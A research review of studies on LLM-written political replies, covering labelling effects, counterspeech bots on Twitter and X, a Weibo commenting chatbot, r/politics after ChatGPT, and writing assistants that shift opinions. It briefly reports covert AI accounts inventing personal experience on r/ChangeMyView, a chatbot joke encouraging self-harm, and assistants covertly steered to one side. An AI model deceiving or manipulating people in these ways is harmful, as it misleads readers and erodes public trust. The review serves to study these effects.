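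Among older participants, the AI label did worse than the human label by an estimated 3.13 points (interval 0.46 to 5.80). Party, education, knowledge of the policy and experience with AI made no clear difference. Because the researchers checked five characteristics, the age result could have arisen by chance and needs replication. If it holds, it would matter for politics because older people vote more.

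### Disliking a source and being moved by its text

In other experiments, people rated text lower when they knew a language model had written it. Palmer and Spirling collected arguments about US politics from crowdworkers and from a language model, then asked other people to judge which were stronger. The model's arguments did at least as well as the human ones when the judges didn't know who had written them, but the judges preferred the human arguments when they did know. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal for answers to popular questions.

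The simplest way to reconcile these findings with the labelling experiment is that readers may dislike a source and still be persuaded by its text. Someone asked to choose the stronger argument can express disapproval of machines in politics by choosing the one a person wrote. They can't do that when asked whether colleges should pay athletes. They may resent that a program made the case and still remember its point about how much money college sport brings in.

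This is probably right, but Gallegos and colleagues found that the AI label made no clear difference to how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they would share it. If people simply dislike AI authors, the label should have lowered both ratings. Perhaps the word "expert" in the label offset the dislike, or perhaps the dislike appears mainly when people can choose a human author instead.

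People can also disapprove of whoever uses the AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) told 3,600 people in the United States and Britain about a campaign's planned outreach, varying whether a human campaigner or a chatbot would conduct it. People considered the chatbot less acceptable and more of a threat to their autonomy, and trusted the organisation behind it less. They hadn't read any persuasive message, so the study measured disapproval separately from persuasion. A party or charity that openly posts LLM replies might persuade some readers while losing the trust of others, a risk that doesn't apply to operators of anonymous accounts because they have no reputation to lose.

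*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes research by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek in which everyone read the same message against their own view. Readers were more open to it if they thought an AI had written it, apparently because they saw AI as informed and as having no wish to persuade them. Most political replies go to someone who disagrees, so labelling a reply as AI-written might sometimes make readers more receptive. This effect would presumably disappear if they learned that a campaign had told the AI what to argue.

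The source may matter more when the argument is weak. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people identical comments on news stories but varied the label saying who wrote them. Readers rated sound comments about equally whatever the label. When a comment's reasoning was faulty, such as treating a tradition as proof, they rated its logic 3.35 out of 5 if it was labelled as human-written and 2.53 if it was labelled as AI-written. The messages in the other labelling experiment were factual and carefully corrected, which may be why their source mattered so little.

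But comments with no label scored only 2.40 when the reasoning was faulty. If readers assume that unlabelled text is human, as most detection experiments suggest, those comments should have scored about as well as the ones labelled as human. The explicit label may have made readers more charitable than an ordinary username would. So it is uncertain how much looking human helps a fake account that makes a weak argument.

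### When a fake person is exposed

Nobody has deceived the readers of a policy message that is labelled as written by an AI. If a platform exposes a fake person in a thread, however, readers learn that somebody lied to them, which gives them a reason to doubt everything else the account posted.

Suppose a reply defending the congestion charge cites a traffic study and adds, "I run a bakery inside the zone and my sales went up." An AI label wouldn't make the study less convincing, but readers who knew there was no bakery would have only the study left as evidence. Many of the covert comments on r/ChangeMyView relied on invented experience like this, whereas the messages in the labelling experiment relied on facts. Gallegos and colleagues expect that labels could reduce persuasion more if AI messages become more personal.

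Learning that language models run a swarm of accounts can also stop readers from seeing the accounts' agreement as a real consensus, even if every argument was sound. An experiment that labels a single message can't measure this effect.

Timing has the opposite effect. Participants in the experiment learned who had supposedly written the message while it was in front of them, but a platform may take weeks to expose an account. By then, most bystanders will have left the thread and may never hear about it. Some of those who do hear may keep their new view because they have forgotten where it came from.

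Exposure may also harm people who did nothing wrong. Joos and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which readers trusted Airbnb hosts less if a label said they had used an AI writing assistant, even though people had written all the profiles. After a platform exposes fake supporters of the congestion charge, real supporters may face the same suspicion. Palmer and Spirling warn of a related "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when the public knows fakes are common. A politician could dismiss real critics as bots, and readers who can't tell the difference would have little way to check.

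## How people respond to LLM replies: engagement, hostility and civility

People who see a reply on a live platform can like the post above it, join the argument or delete their own posts. Researchers can count these actions without asking anyone's opinion. Most experiments that do this test counterspeech, which often aims to stop hostile posts rather than change the poster's mind.

### Fewer likes under hostile tweets

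Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, tested LLM replies on Polish-language Twitter in August and September 2023. Four times a day, their software searched for recent tweets hateful towards Ukrainian refugees and randomly assigned each one, with equal probability, to receive a reply or no reply. GPT-4 wrote replies of up to 200 characters, drawing on 23 articles that the team checked. A person approved each reply before it was posted from an account that identified itself as a bot. The team posted 753 replies and left 729 tweets unanswered as a control group.

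The researchers measured engagement as a tweet's new likes divided by its new views. They took the final counts six days after the experiment's last reply, so they followed the earliest tweets for about a month. Dividing by views makes sense because widely seen tweets collect more likes whatever people think of them. But the ratio is erratic for tweets with few new views, so the researchers first left out tweets with fewer than 10, then those with fewer than 100. They also separated original tweets from replies.

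| Hateful tweets | Likes per 100 views, unanswered | Likes per 100 views, answered | Change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at least 10 new views | 3.46 | 2.66 | −23% | 0.027 |
| Original, at least 100 new views | 3.65 | 3.37 | −8% | 0.279 |
| Replies, at least 10 new views | 3.31 | 3.62 | +8% | 0.775 |
| Replies, at least 100 new views | 3.79 | 3.19 | −16% | 0.148 |

The main finding, a fall of more than 20 per cent (first row), is the only clear result of the four, and even that is weaker than it looks. The *p* values appear to count only differences in the direction the researchers hoped for, which would explain why an 8 per cent rise has such a high value. Counting both directions would roughly double the first value to 0.05, and allowing for four comparisons would raise it to about 0.2. A second test gave 0.003, but this is too low because the test treated the average for answered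 tweets as if it had no sampling error.

The tweets in the second row are also counted in the first, so most of the fall must come from tweets that gained between 10 and 99 views, which were about half of the original tweets. A rough calculation from the table suggests that their likes fell from about 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 views. For a tweet that gains 30 views, that means about 0.6 likes instead of one. Podolak and colleagues suggest that popular tweets already have so many replies that one more makes little difference. This is plausible, but the popular tweets are the ones that most people see.

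Choosing the tweets by views causes another problem, because the views came after the reply. A quarter of the unanswered original tweets gained at least 1,701 views, compared with 606 for the answered ones. The replies may have reduced the tweets' reach, or the two groups may have differed from the start. For instance, reviewers dropped some tweets from the answered group because GPT-4's reply was poor or off-topic, but the control group had no replies to reject.

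The evidence that the bot provoked further replies is stronger. Other users' replies rose from 0.32 to 0.81 per 100 views under original tweets with at least 10 new views, and from 0.28 to 1.34 under tweets that were already replies. The increases were much smaller for tweets with at least 100 new views. Podolak and colleagues didn't analyse the content of the extra replies, which may have included both people joining the bot in defending refugees and people telling it to go away.

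It is also unclear why readers withheld likes. They may have found the tweet less convincing, or agreed with it but not wanted to be seen liking a tweet that someone had rebuked. Donati and Song found the opposite on Facebook, where opposing comments prompted a post's supporters to react more.

### Tailored and generic replies on X

In June and July 2024, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, replied to X users who had written hateful posts, most of them about religious or ethnic groups. They tracked these users, rather than the audience, for two weeks. The analysis covers 2,664 users, randomly assigned to five groups. One group got no reply. Two groups got an appeal to empathy with the people attacked, and two got a warning that such posts could harm the user's own reputation. For each strategy, users in one group got one of five generic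 messages written by the researchers, and users in the other got a reply of 30 to 40 words that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, had tailored to their post.

The accounts that sent the replies had ordinary English names, posted about sunsets and shared content from NASA, so recipients had no indication that a model might be involved. The researchers counted how many users deleted the original post and how many hateful posts those users wrote afterwards. They also measured the change in toxicity, a score from Google software that estimates how hostile a text is.

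| Reply received | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| LLM empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| LLM warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

After adjusting for users' earlier behaviour, Bär and colleagues found that generic warnings reduced later hateful posts by 1.03 per user compared with no reply (*p* = 0.022). LLM warnings had no clear effect, and users who got them wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got generic warnings (*p* = 0.032). There was no clear difference in the number of hateful posts after LLM and generic appeals to empathy, but toxicity rose by 2.8 percentage points more after the LLM appeals (*p* = 0.048).

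Users who got LLM warnings posted about as much hate as users who got no reply, so the tailored warnings seem to have been useless rather than harmful, and "backfire" is too strong a word for their effect on hateful posting. The LLM replies did clearly worse than no reply only on deletions. Users who got an LLM appeal to empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post (*p* = 0.035). If the groups were about equal in size, that result depends on roughly 20 deletions in the empathy group and 38 in the no-reply group. The generic appeals did almost as badly, so the cause may be the appeal to empathy rather than the model.

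The researchers made 18 comparisons in their main analysis and found four with a *p* value below 0.05, when about one would be expected by chance if no reply had any effect. The gap between the two kinds of warning also became less certain (*p* = 0.107) in a further analysis that let the effect differ for users who pay for X. Overall, the study gives good evidence that a single tailored LLM reply doesn't greatly improve the behaviour of people who post hate on X, and weak evidence that it makes their behaviour worse.

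The reason the generic warnings did better is less clear. The LLM replies were tailored and the human ones were not, so the study can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of authorship. Doing so would take two more groups, one receiving generic messages written by a model and the other receiving tailored replies written by people. Bär and colleagues suggest that recipients may have recognised the tailored text as machine-written and felt deceived. They didn't measure this, and most detection experiments suggest that few people would recognise a 40-word reply as machine-written. A tailored reply also restates what the user said and explains why it is harmful, which may give an angry person more to argue with.

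*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports a more favourable result for tailored replies, but it evaluated how good the replies seemed rather than what hateful users did next. Both findings can be right, because a reply that explains exactly what is wrong with a post may impress onlookers while irritating the person who wrote the post.

Results may also depend on the platform, or at least on when it was studied. *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (2025) describes an earlier Twitter experiment with 1,350 users in which empathy was the only strategy that consistently reduced hateful behaviour. Bär and colleagues modelled their generic messages on that work, but their appeals to empathy did not help. They suspect that X has since become more hostile and that users now face fewer consequences for what they post.

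Replies written by people don't reliably reduce hostility either. In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) report an experiment run on Reddit in 2019 and 2020. Their software detected personal insults and replied with one of 35 messages the researchers had written, such as an offer of a hug or a request to keep things civil. In the following week, users who got no reply posted an average of 1.14 insults, while the averages for users who got one of the seven kinds of reply ranged from 1.17 to 1.28.

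Hemphill and colleagues conclude that such replies can reduce insults, and that messages appreciating something about the argument work best. But their statistical model predicts that appreciation reduces the number of insults only among users whose comments in the previous month were more than about 5 per cent insults, and increases it among everyone else. A moderator could send these messages only to users who often post insults, though someone should first test that rule on new users.

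### Getting a better answer

The people in those experiments had just posted abuse, but Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) studied ordinary disagreement in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*. In the summer of 2023, they asked roughly 3,300 party supporters in the United States and Britain to imagine a social media post about a political issue that mattered to them, and write down their position and reasons. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument, which participants saw as a reply from another user and answered as they would on social media.

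The researchers built each counterargument from four parts, each a sentence or two long, and randomly varied every part:

- The opening was respectful or sarcastic.
- The next part named the participant's party, named the rival party or named no party.
- The objection cited evidence or merely expressed an emotion such as anger or sadness.
- The ending offered to keep talking or said that compromise was unlikely.

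Three people then coded the participants' answers. A high-quality answer had to link a reason clearly to a position or show willingness to compromise, without being disrespectful or attacking a party. A respectful tone raised the share of such answers by nine percentage points, evidence by six, and openness to compromise by five. Not mentioning a party raised it by four or five. Combining all four raised the predicted share from 24 to 47 per cent.

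The share was 47 per cent among the 151 people who saw exactly that best combination and 29 per cent among the 148 who saw the opposite one. These groups are small, and the interval for the 18-point difference runs from about 7 to 29 points, so the effect is probably large but may be smaller than the predicted doubling.

Participants also tended to answer sarcasm with disrespect and offers of compromise with offers of their own. When a reply began with sarcasm, including evidence still improved the answers.

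The reply's style made no measurable difference to how strongly participants held their position or how certain they were of it. Polite, evidence-based replies didn't persuade noticeably more than rude, emotional ones. Because every participant read a counterargument, the experiment can't show whether both kinds changed participants' minds or neither did. Participants had also chosen issues they cared about, on which opinions are probably hard to change.

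The benefits came from the style of the replies, and a person who wrote in the same style might get equally good answers. A model's advantage may be that it can keep to that style even in its thousandth reply, without a person's fatigue or anger. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues asked everyone to respond, but outside a survey many people wouldn't answer at all. A polite but dull reply that readers scroll past would look worse on a live platform than it did in this study.

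### An account that replies unasked

Comment Robert, an account on the large Chinese social media platform Weibo, openly identifies itself as a chatbot and comments on people's posts uninvited. It became popular in early 2024 and had more than 1.7 million followers by June 2025. In *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 3,900 exchanges that users had submitted, mostly as screenshots, to a Weibo account called the Robert Victims Alliance. Many submissions included the user's opinion of Robert's comment.

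Most of the posts were about personal feelings, relationships, study or work, but some concerned public issues, such as whether high-speed trains should sell sanitary pads. Some users thanked Robert and gave it affectionate nicknames, including "little radish head". Others were angry or disappointed because they found its comments sarcastic or insincere. According to software that scored the emotional tone of each text, users who had posted something gloomy often sounded more positive after Robert's comment. Some users who had posted something cheerful ended up angry.

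Robert's comments scored low for toxicity on the same Google software that Bär and colleagues used. But when Chen, Yan and colleagues read a sample themselves, they found hostility that the software had missed. An early version of Robert answered a user's complaint about confiscated razor blades with a joke that encouraged self-harm. Other users felt mocked by Robert's exaggerated praise. Experiments that use toxicity scores to measure whether people become more civil may miss the same kind of polite hostility.

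A corpus of user-submitted screenshots is self-selected, as the researchers acknowledge. People submit exchanges that are funny, touching or outrageous, and rarely submit dull ones. Suppose Robert writes 1,000 comments, of which 950 are harmless and 50 are hurtful. If recipients submit 1 per cent of the harmless comments and 40 per cent of the hurtful ones, the corpus will contain about 10 harmless comments and 20 hurtful ones. About two-thirds of the corpus would be hurtful, compared with 5 per cent of what Robert wrote.

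The screenshots therefore show the range of reactions that an unsolicited machine reply can provoke, but not how common each one is. They also don't show that Robert cheered anyone up. People who post at a low moment often feel better a few hours later anyway, and those who submit screenshots are writing about an odd encounter with a chatbot rather than their original trouble.

### Likes, manners and beliefs

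A hostile post can lose likes while its author and readers remain as hostile as before. The generic warnings on X, for example, told users that hateful posts could damage their reputation, but didn't defend the group under attack. A user who posts less after reading one may only have learned to be careful. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) similarly notes that counterspeech has reduced later hate speech in experiments, but that studies of arguments across party lines suggest it may not change beliefs.

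Civil words also do not guarantee civil behaviour later. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users who had posted toxic comments to talk privately with a chatbot about their online behaviour. In the second version of the study, 34 per cent of the conversations contained some self-reflection, and a few users said they wanted to change. But the researchers found no significant change in toxic behaviour over the following month, compared with users who had agreed to take part but had no conversation.

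A poster who answers rudely may still have taken in a fact that weakens their view, and a bystander may change their mind without anyone being able to tell. Votes wouldn't reveal such a change, so the covert accounts' comment karma on r/ChangeMyView is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that civility and division rose together on Reddit's largest political forum.

| Study | Main outcome | Group with no reply | Replies written by people | Measured stance on the issue |
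|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podolak and colleagues | Likes and replies per view | Yes | No | No |
| Bär and colleagues | Deletions, later hateful posts, toxicity | Yes | Yes, but generic | No |
| Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues | Quality of participants' answers | No | No | Yes |
| Chen, Yan and colleagues | Feelings in submitted posts | No | No | No |
| Hemphill and colleagues | Later insults | Yes | Yes, with no LLM replies | No |

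Bär and colleagues' experiment is the only one of these that compares LLM replies with human-written ones, and its human-written replies were ten stock messages. A motivated person who read and answered each post might have done better than Llama 3, or might have annoyed people just as much. None of the field experiments measured people's views of refugees or minorities before and after a reply, so they can't show whether LLM replies change minds.

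Whether a reaction counts as success also depends on the poster's goal. In Poland, GPT-4's replies attracted several times as many further replies on some tweets. That is a concern for a moderator who wants a hateful tweet to fade away, but it might suit an influence operation that wants Poles to quarrel about refugees.

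## When people use a language model to write their own replies

Someone who lets a language model draft a reply usually posts it under their own name, as their own opinion. If many people do this, a forum could start to sound more partisan even though no one is running a campaign, and the people posting the replies might come to believe what they post.

Wang and colleagues conducted the largest study of this possibility, collecting 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 users of r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They concluded that liberals and conservatives there wrote more partisan but politer comments after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their tables support the increase in politeness better than the increase in partisanship.

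### Comparing two winters

People may write differently in December than in October for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. To account for this, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how comments on the forum changed between September–November 2022 and December 2022–February 2023, then subtracted the change between the same months a year earlier, before ChatGPT was released.

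Their regression predicts a comment's political slant from who wrote it, whether it comes from the later year, whether it comes after 30 November in either year, and whether both are true. The coefficient on that last term is the estimated effect of ChatGPT. Because the regression accounts for the author, it compares each person's comments with their own earlier or later ones. It assumes that, without ChatGPT, slant would have changed by the same amount in both winters.

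The researchers scored slant by looking for phrases that one party used more than the other in the 2021 Congressional Record. For example, "gun violence" counts as liberal and "gas prices" as conservative. Scores run from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). Commenters counted as liberal-leaning if their comments between 1 June and 1 December 2021 averaged below zero, and as conservative-leaning if they averaged above zero.

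This score probably measures topics as much as positions. A liberal who complains that Republicans only talk about gas prices would score as conservative. The forum has a reputation for leaning left, yet the conservative-leaning group wrote 3.5 million of the comments and the liberal-leaning group 2.2 million. The researchers compared their score with seven machine-learning measures of slant, and each explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in the score. All seven relationships were positive and statistically significant, but even a trivial relationship is significant in a sample of nearly seven million.

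The estimated effect of ChatGPT was −0.0030 for liberal-leaning authors and 0.0026 for conservative-leaning ones, so each group appeared to move further from the centre. The shift is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues call it substantial because it would push a median comment into the most extreme 30 per cent of its side. But at least half of all comments score exactly zero, presumably because they contain no partisan phrases, so any movement away from zero takes a comment past all of them.

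### The year that moved

The table gives each group's average slant relative to autumn 2021, in thousandths of a point. These averages are sums of the regression's coefficients, and they show where the effect comes from.

| | Sep–Nov 2021 | Dec 2021–Feb 2022 | Sep–Nov 2022 | Dec 2022–Feb 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning authors | 0 | +2.9 | +4.3 | +4.2 |
| Conservative-leaning authors | 0 | −2.9 | −2.0 | −2.3 |

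After ChatGPT's release, liberals' comments moved left by 0.0001 and conservatives' by 0.0003, so neither camp became noticeably more partisan. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the previous winter, before ChatGPT existed, when both camps moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a deviation from the earlier year's pattern rather than the camps moving apart in absolute terms. This could still be a real effect of ChatGPT, but only if both camps would otherwise have moved towards the centre again in the second winter.

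There is good reason to think they wouldn't have. The researchers classified authors using the period from June to 1 December 2021, which includes all of the first autumn in the table. Suppose someone posts three comments that autumn and one happens to mention gun violence. The researchers classify this person as liberal-leaning. Over the winter the person writes about other things, scores zero, and seems to have moved to the right. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen for an extreme score to score closer to average the next time. It would affect the first winter but not the second, because the classification period had ended long before autumn 2022.

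If this is the explanation, the bias should be largest for people who post rarely, because an average of a few comments mostly reflects chance. The estimated effect was about four times as large among less active authors (−0.0082 for liberals and 0.0072 for conservatives) as among the most active tenth. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to less active authors using ChatGPT more. But in the winter of ChatGPT's release, less active liberals and conservatives both moved very slightly towards the centre.

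The researchers' placebo tests, which pretend that ChatGPT came out on some other date, give a further check. The estimates are again in thousandths.

| Date tested | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors | Where the classification period falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | −3.0 | +2.6 | Before the cutoff, comparison year |
| Six months earlier | +3.6 | −2.0 | After the cutoff, comparison year |
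| One year earlier | +3.3 | −3.0 | Before the cutoff, tested year |
| Midterm elections, 8 November 2022 | −0.9 | −0.4 | Both sides of the cutoff, comparison year |

A placebo test should find roughly no effect, but two of these three found effects as large as the main one, in the opposite direction. The researchers reasonably argue that this rules out an existing trend towards polarisation, but it doesn't explain why dates on which nothing happened produce such large effects. Regression to the mean does explain them, because authors look most partisan in whichever months the researchers used to classify them. All four rows fit the pattern this would produce. The camps seem to move apart when those months come before the cutoff in the comparison year, and together when the months come after it or fall in the tested year instead. When the months cover both sides of the cutoff, the effect should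 be small.

The estimated polarisation begins in the week of ChatGPT's release, but so would the bias, because the classification period ended on 1 December 2021, almost exactly a year before the release. A reanalysis could settle whether the bias explains the result by classifying authors on comments from before September 2021. Until someone does that, the study is very weak evidence that ChatGPT polarised the forum.

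### Which comments had help

Wang and colleagues explain polarisation by saying that LLM-assisted replies lean towards the posts they answer. This explanation relies on information about who wrote with a language model, which the main regression doesn't use.

The researchers identified such replies with a detector that OpenAI had trained to recognise text by GPT-2, a model from 2019. The detector gives every comment a "human probability", and they labelled the lowest-scoring 30 per cent as LLM-assisted. But ChatGPT was available in only one of the four three-month periods. If comments were spread evenly over the four, it could have helped with at most 25 per cent of them.

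The average comment scored only 28.6 per cent human, and half scored below 16.5 per cent, though people must have written nearly all of them. The paper also prints one comment whose author says that ChatGPT wrote it, and that comment scored 13 per cent. A quarter of all comments scored below 1 per cent, so the cutoff for the lowest 30 per cent is probably about 4 per cent or less, which would mean that the one confirmed ChatGPT comment counts as human.

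Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also found the OpenAI detector unreliable. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, they tested 14 detectors on a mixture of human text and text by 12 language models. The OpenAI detector was right 61.5 per cent of the time, and the best detector was right 97.9 per cent of the time. The best detector flagged 1.31 per cent of Reddit comments as machine-written at the start of 2022 and 2.45 per cent by mid-2024. Since it wrongly flags about 1.7 per cent of human comments, the true share of machine-written comments was probably very small throughout.

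La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, studied r/politics itself and found that machine-written comments peaked at 1.28 per cent in September 2023, six months after the other study's data end. They surely missed some, because they counted only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) that were detected with at least 99 per cent confidence. But suppose a model helped with 2 per cent of the comments posted after ChatGPT's release, and the OpenAI detector caught every one. If the other researchers labelled 30 per cent of all comments from that period as LLM-assisted, about 14 in every 15 labels would still be wrong.

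Wang and colleagues reply that they aren't trying to judge individual comments, and that random errors average out over millions of them. They also got similar results when they labelled the lowest 10 or 50 per cent. But these errors aren't random, because the labelled comments are longer and more formulaic than the rest, and a different cutoff selects more or fewer comments of the same kind. Even the lowest 10 per cent would be several times as many comments as a model is likely to have helped with.

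A long comment is also more likely to repeat phrases from the post it answers. If a conservative posts about gas prices, a long reply that disagrees will probably mention gas prices and score as conservative. The researchers found that labelled replies leaned further towards the post than other replies did, and they interpret this as sycophancy. But people repeating the topic could produce the same pattern. The researchers could check by labelling replies from the year before ChatGPT in the same way. If those replies lean just as far towards the post, sycophancy doesn't explain the pattern.

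The signs that less active authors took up ChatGPT are also doubtful. Compared with the change over the earlier winter, their comments grew by about three words and the detector rated them less likely to be human. But within the winter of ChatGPT's release, the average length changed by less than a fifth of a word, and the detector's average probability that a comment was human rose by 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points. Most of the difference again comes from the first winter, when comments became shorter. This is probably because authors had to use a partisan phrase to be classified as liberal or conservative. Long comments are more likely to contain one, so the classification would have picked out people who had recently written at length.

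Language models may still affect political forums. There were so few LLM-assisted comments in the first three months that even a large effect on each of them would barely have changed the forum's average. Data from 2026 would be a much better test, though comparison months without language models are now years in the past. Researchers could compare communities instead of years, as *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) did for question-and-answer forums. It found that machine-written comments had accumulated no faster there than in other communities. However, a rise across all of Reddit would cancel out in such a comparison.

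### A slightly politer forum

The evidence on civility is better. Hostility, which the researchers measured by how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", fell by about 0.004 in both camps. This is a small change, about 0.03 standard deviations, but it did happen in the winter of ChatGPT's release. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. That drop was not significant at the 5 per cent level, though it was clearer when the researchers averaged each author's comments by day.

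ChatGPT may not have caused the fall in hostility. The months before its release included a midterm election campaign, unlike the same months of 2021, and tempers may have cooled after the vote. The placebo tests covered only slant, so they don't rule this out. Hostility also fell more among the most active authors, whom the researchers consider less likely to use ChatGPT, and it fell in comments labelled as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite LLM-assisted comments changed the forum's norms and that everyone else adapted. But perhaps only one comment in 50 was LLM-assisted, which seems too few to have that effect within three months.

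Even a sound estimate of slant or hostility would apply only to what people wrote. The researchers stress that people who post more liberal or politer comments haven't necessarily become more liberal or kinder.

### How a model changes the opinion it is given

Experiments avoid the detection problem because the researchers know which text a model wrote. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with a political proposition, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

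Writers changed the model's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, and in 63 per cent of cases they preferred it to their own. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale when a model had helped them, and they also seemed friendlier and less angry.

Wang and colleagues describe the same combination of partisanship and courtesy, and here the evidence for it is good. The mechanism differs, however, because these models had no opponent's post to agree with. They overstated the writer's own view, and did so most when they had only a rating or a list of reasons to work from. It is unclear what they would do if they were also given an opponent's post, since sycophancy towards the post would move them towards the opponent's view.

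Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning them about it didn't make them edit more. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't clearly help either. Software that generated several drafts and picked the one closest to the writer's stance cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. Writers then preferred the model's text less often (49 per cent of the time instead of 59), apparently because it also sounded less confident and clear.

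Röttger and colleagues also tested persuasion, with 7,996 new readers who rated their agreement before and after reading. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than paragraphs people had written alone. The advantage was 2.87 points where the model had greatly changed how the writer came across, and close to zero where it had changed little. This larger advantage may partly reflect weaker human paragraphs rather than the persuasive effect of exaggeration, because models changed weak paragraphs more than strong ones. The paragraphs were about three times as long as the average comment on r/politics.

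### Coming to believe a suggestion

Most of those writers started with a view and got back a stronger version of it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) instead studied an assistant set up to favor one side. They asked 1,506 Americans to answer a post on an imitation Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second, and could accept them word by word. Using instructions the participants couldn't see, the researchers had the model argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

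People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. An assistant critical of social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. Laziness explains some of the effect, which was largest among people who finished quickly. But the effect was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant.

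Participants then gave their own opinion in a survey. Among people who had written alone, 35 per cent said social media is good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who had the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

Few people noticed the bias. Only 10 per cent said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it shared their view, and 30 per cent did when it opposed their view. This makes it less likely that participants were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because people might have felt bound to defend them, but random assignment makes the groups comparable.

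However, Jakesch and colleagues chose their topic because people have mixed feelings about it, which made opinions easier to change. Someone arguing about abortion on r/politics would probably be harder to persuade. They also asked about opinions only once, minutes after participants finished writing. The comparison group saw no arguments, so the suggestions might have worked the same way as any persuasive text people read.

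A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, addresses some of these doubts. It reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics were more political and included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias didn't prevent the shift, and that suggestions had a stronger effect than giving people the arguments already written. If that is right, composing the text affects attitudes as well as reading it, possibly because people infer what they think partly from what they have just written.

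This suggests that writing a reply with an LLM could change the mind of the person posting it, even if nobody else reads it. The effect depends on the assistant consistently favoring one side, though. The assistants in the experiments had instructions to take a side, whereas people normally ask a model to help with a view they already hold.

### Small edits and a simulated public

Ordinary assistants may still favour one side of an issue. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* tested nine language models by having them draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. The models had instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning. Software scored each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), before and after the edit.

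The models did not preserve meaning exactly. Google's small open model Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable on every topic in one collection except atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted posts in similar directions. Their edits correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions in their answers to direct questions, so those answers would not reliably predict how a model edits.

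Software measured these shifts by scoring how closely each text resembled known favourable and unfavourable texts, so it might have counted a model's cheerful tone as support. The researchers found that telling a model to take a conservative or liberal viewpoint moved the scores in the expected direction, which is reassuring, but they did not ask people whether the edited posts seemed to take a different position.

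A platform can also introduce political bias through its instructions to a model, intentionally or not. The same researchers took the published instructions for a button on X that asks Grok, the platform's model, to explain a post, and applied them to 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's explanations supported the post's stance more often when the post opposed abortion rights, by an estimated 24 percentage points (interval 9 to 38). When the researchers removed an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant. The posts dated from 2016 and covered one subject, so the result shows only that a single instruction can affect a model's bias.

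The study's claim about collective opinion comes from a mathematical model instead. Everyone in a network starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates it:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of the opinions in neighbours' posts

Each person has a stubbornness λ. A language model edits people's posts, so their neighbours see slightly altered opinions, adjust to them, and write posts that the model alters again. In the simplest version, each edit moves a post a fixed fraction *s* of the way towards the model's preferred position. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is balanced, the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from one round of edits multiplied by (1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)*s*).

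Suppose average support for a congestion charge is 0.45, and each edit moves posts a tenth of the way towards 0.70. One round of edits raises the average support expressed in posts by 0.025. The eventual change in opinion depends heavily on stubbornness:

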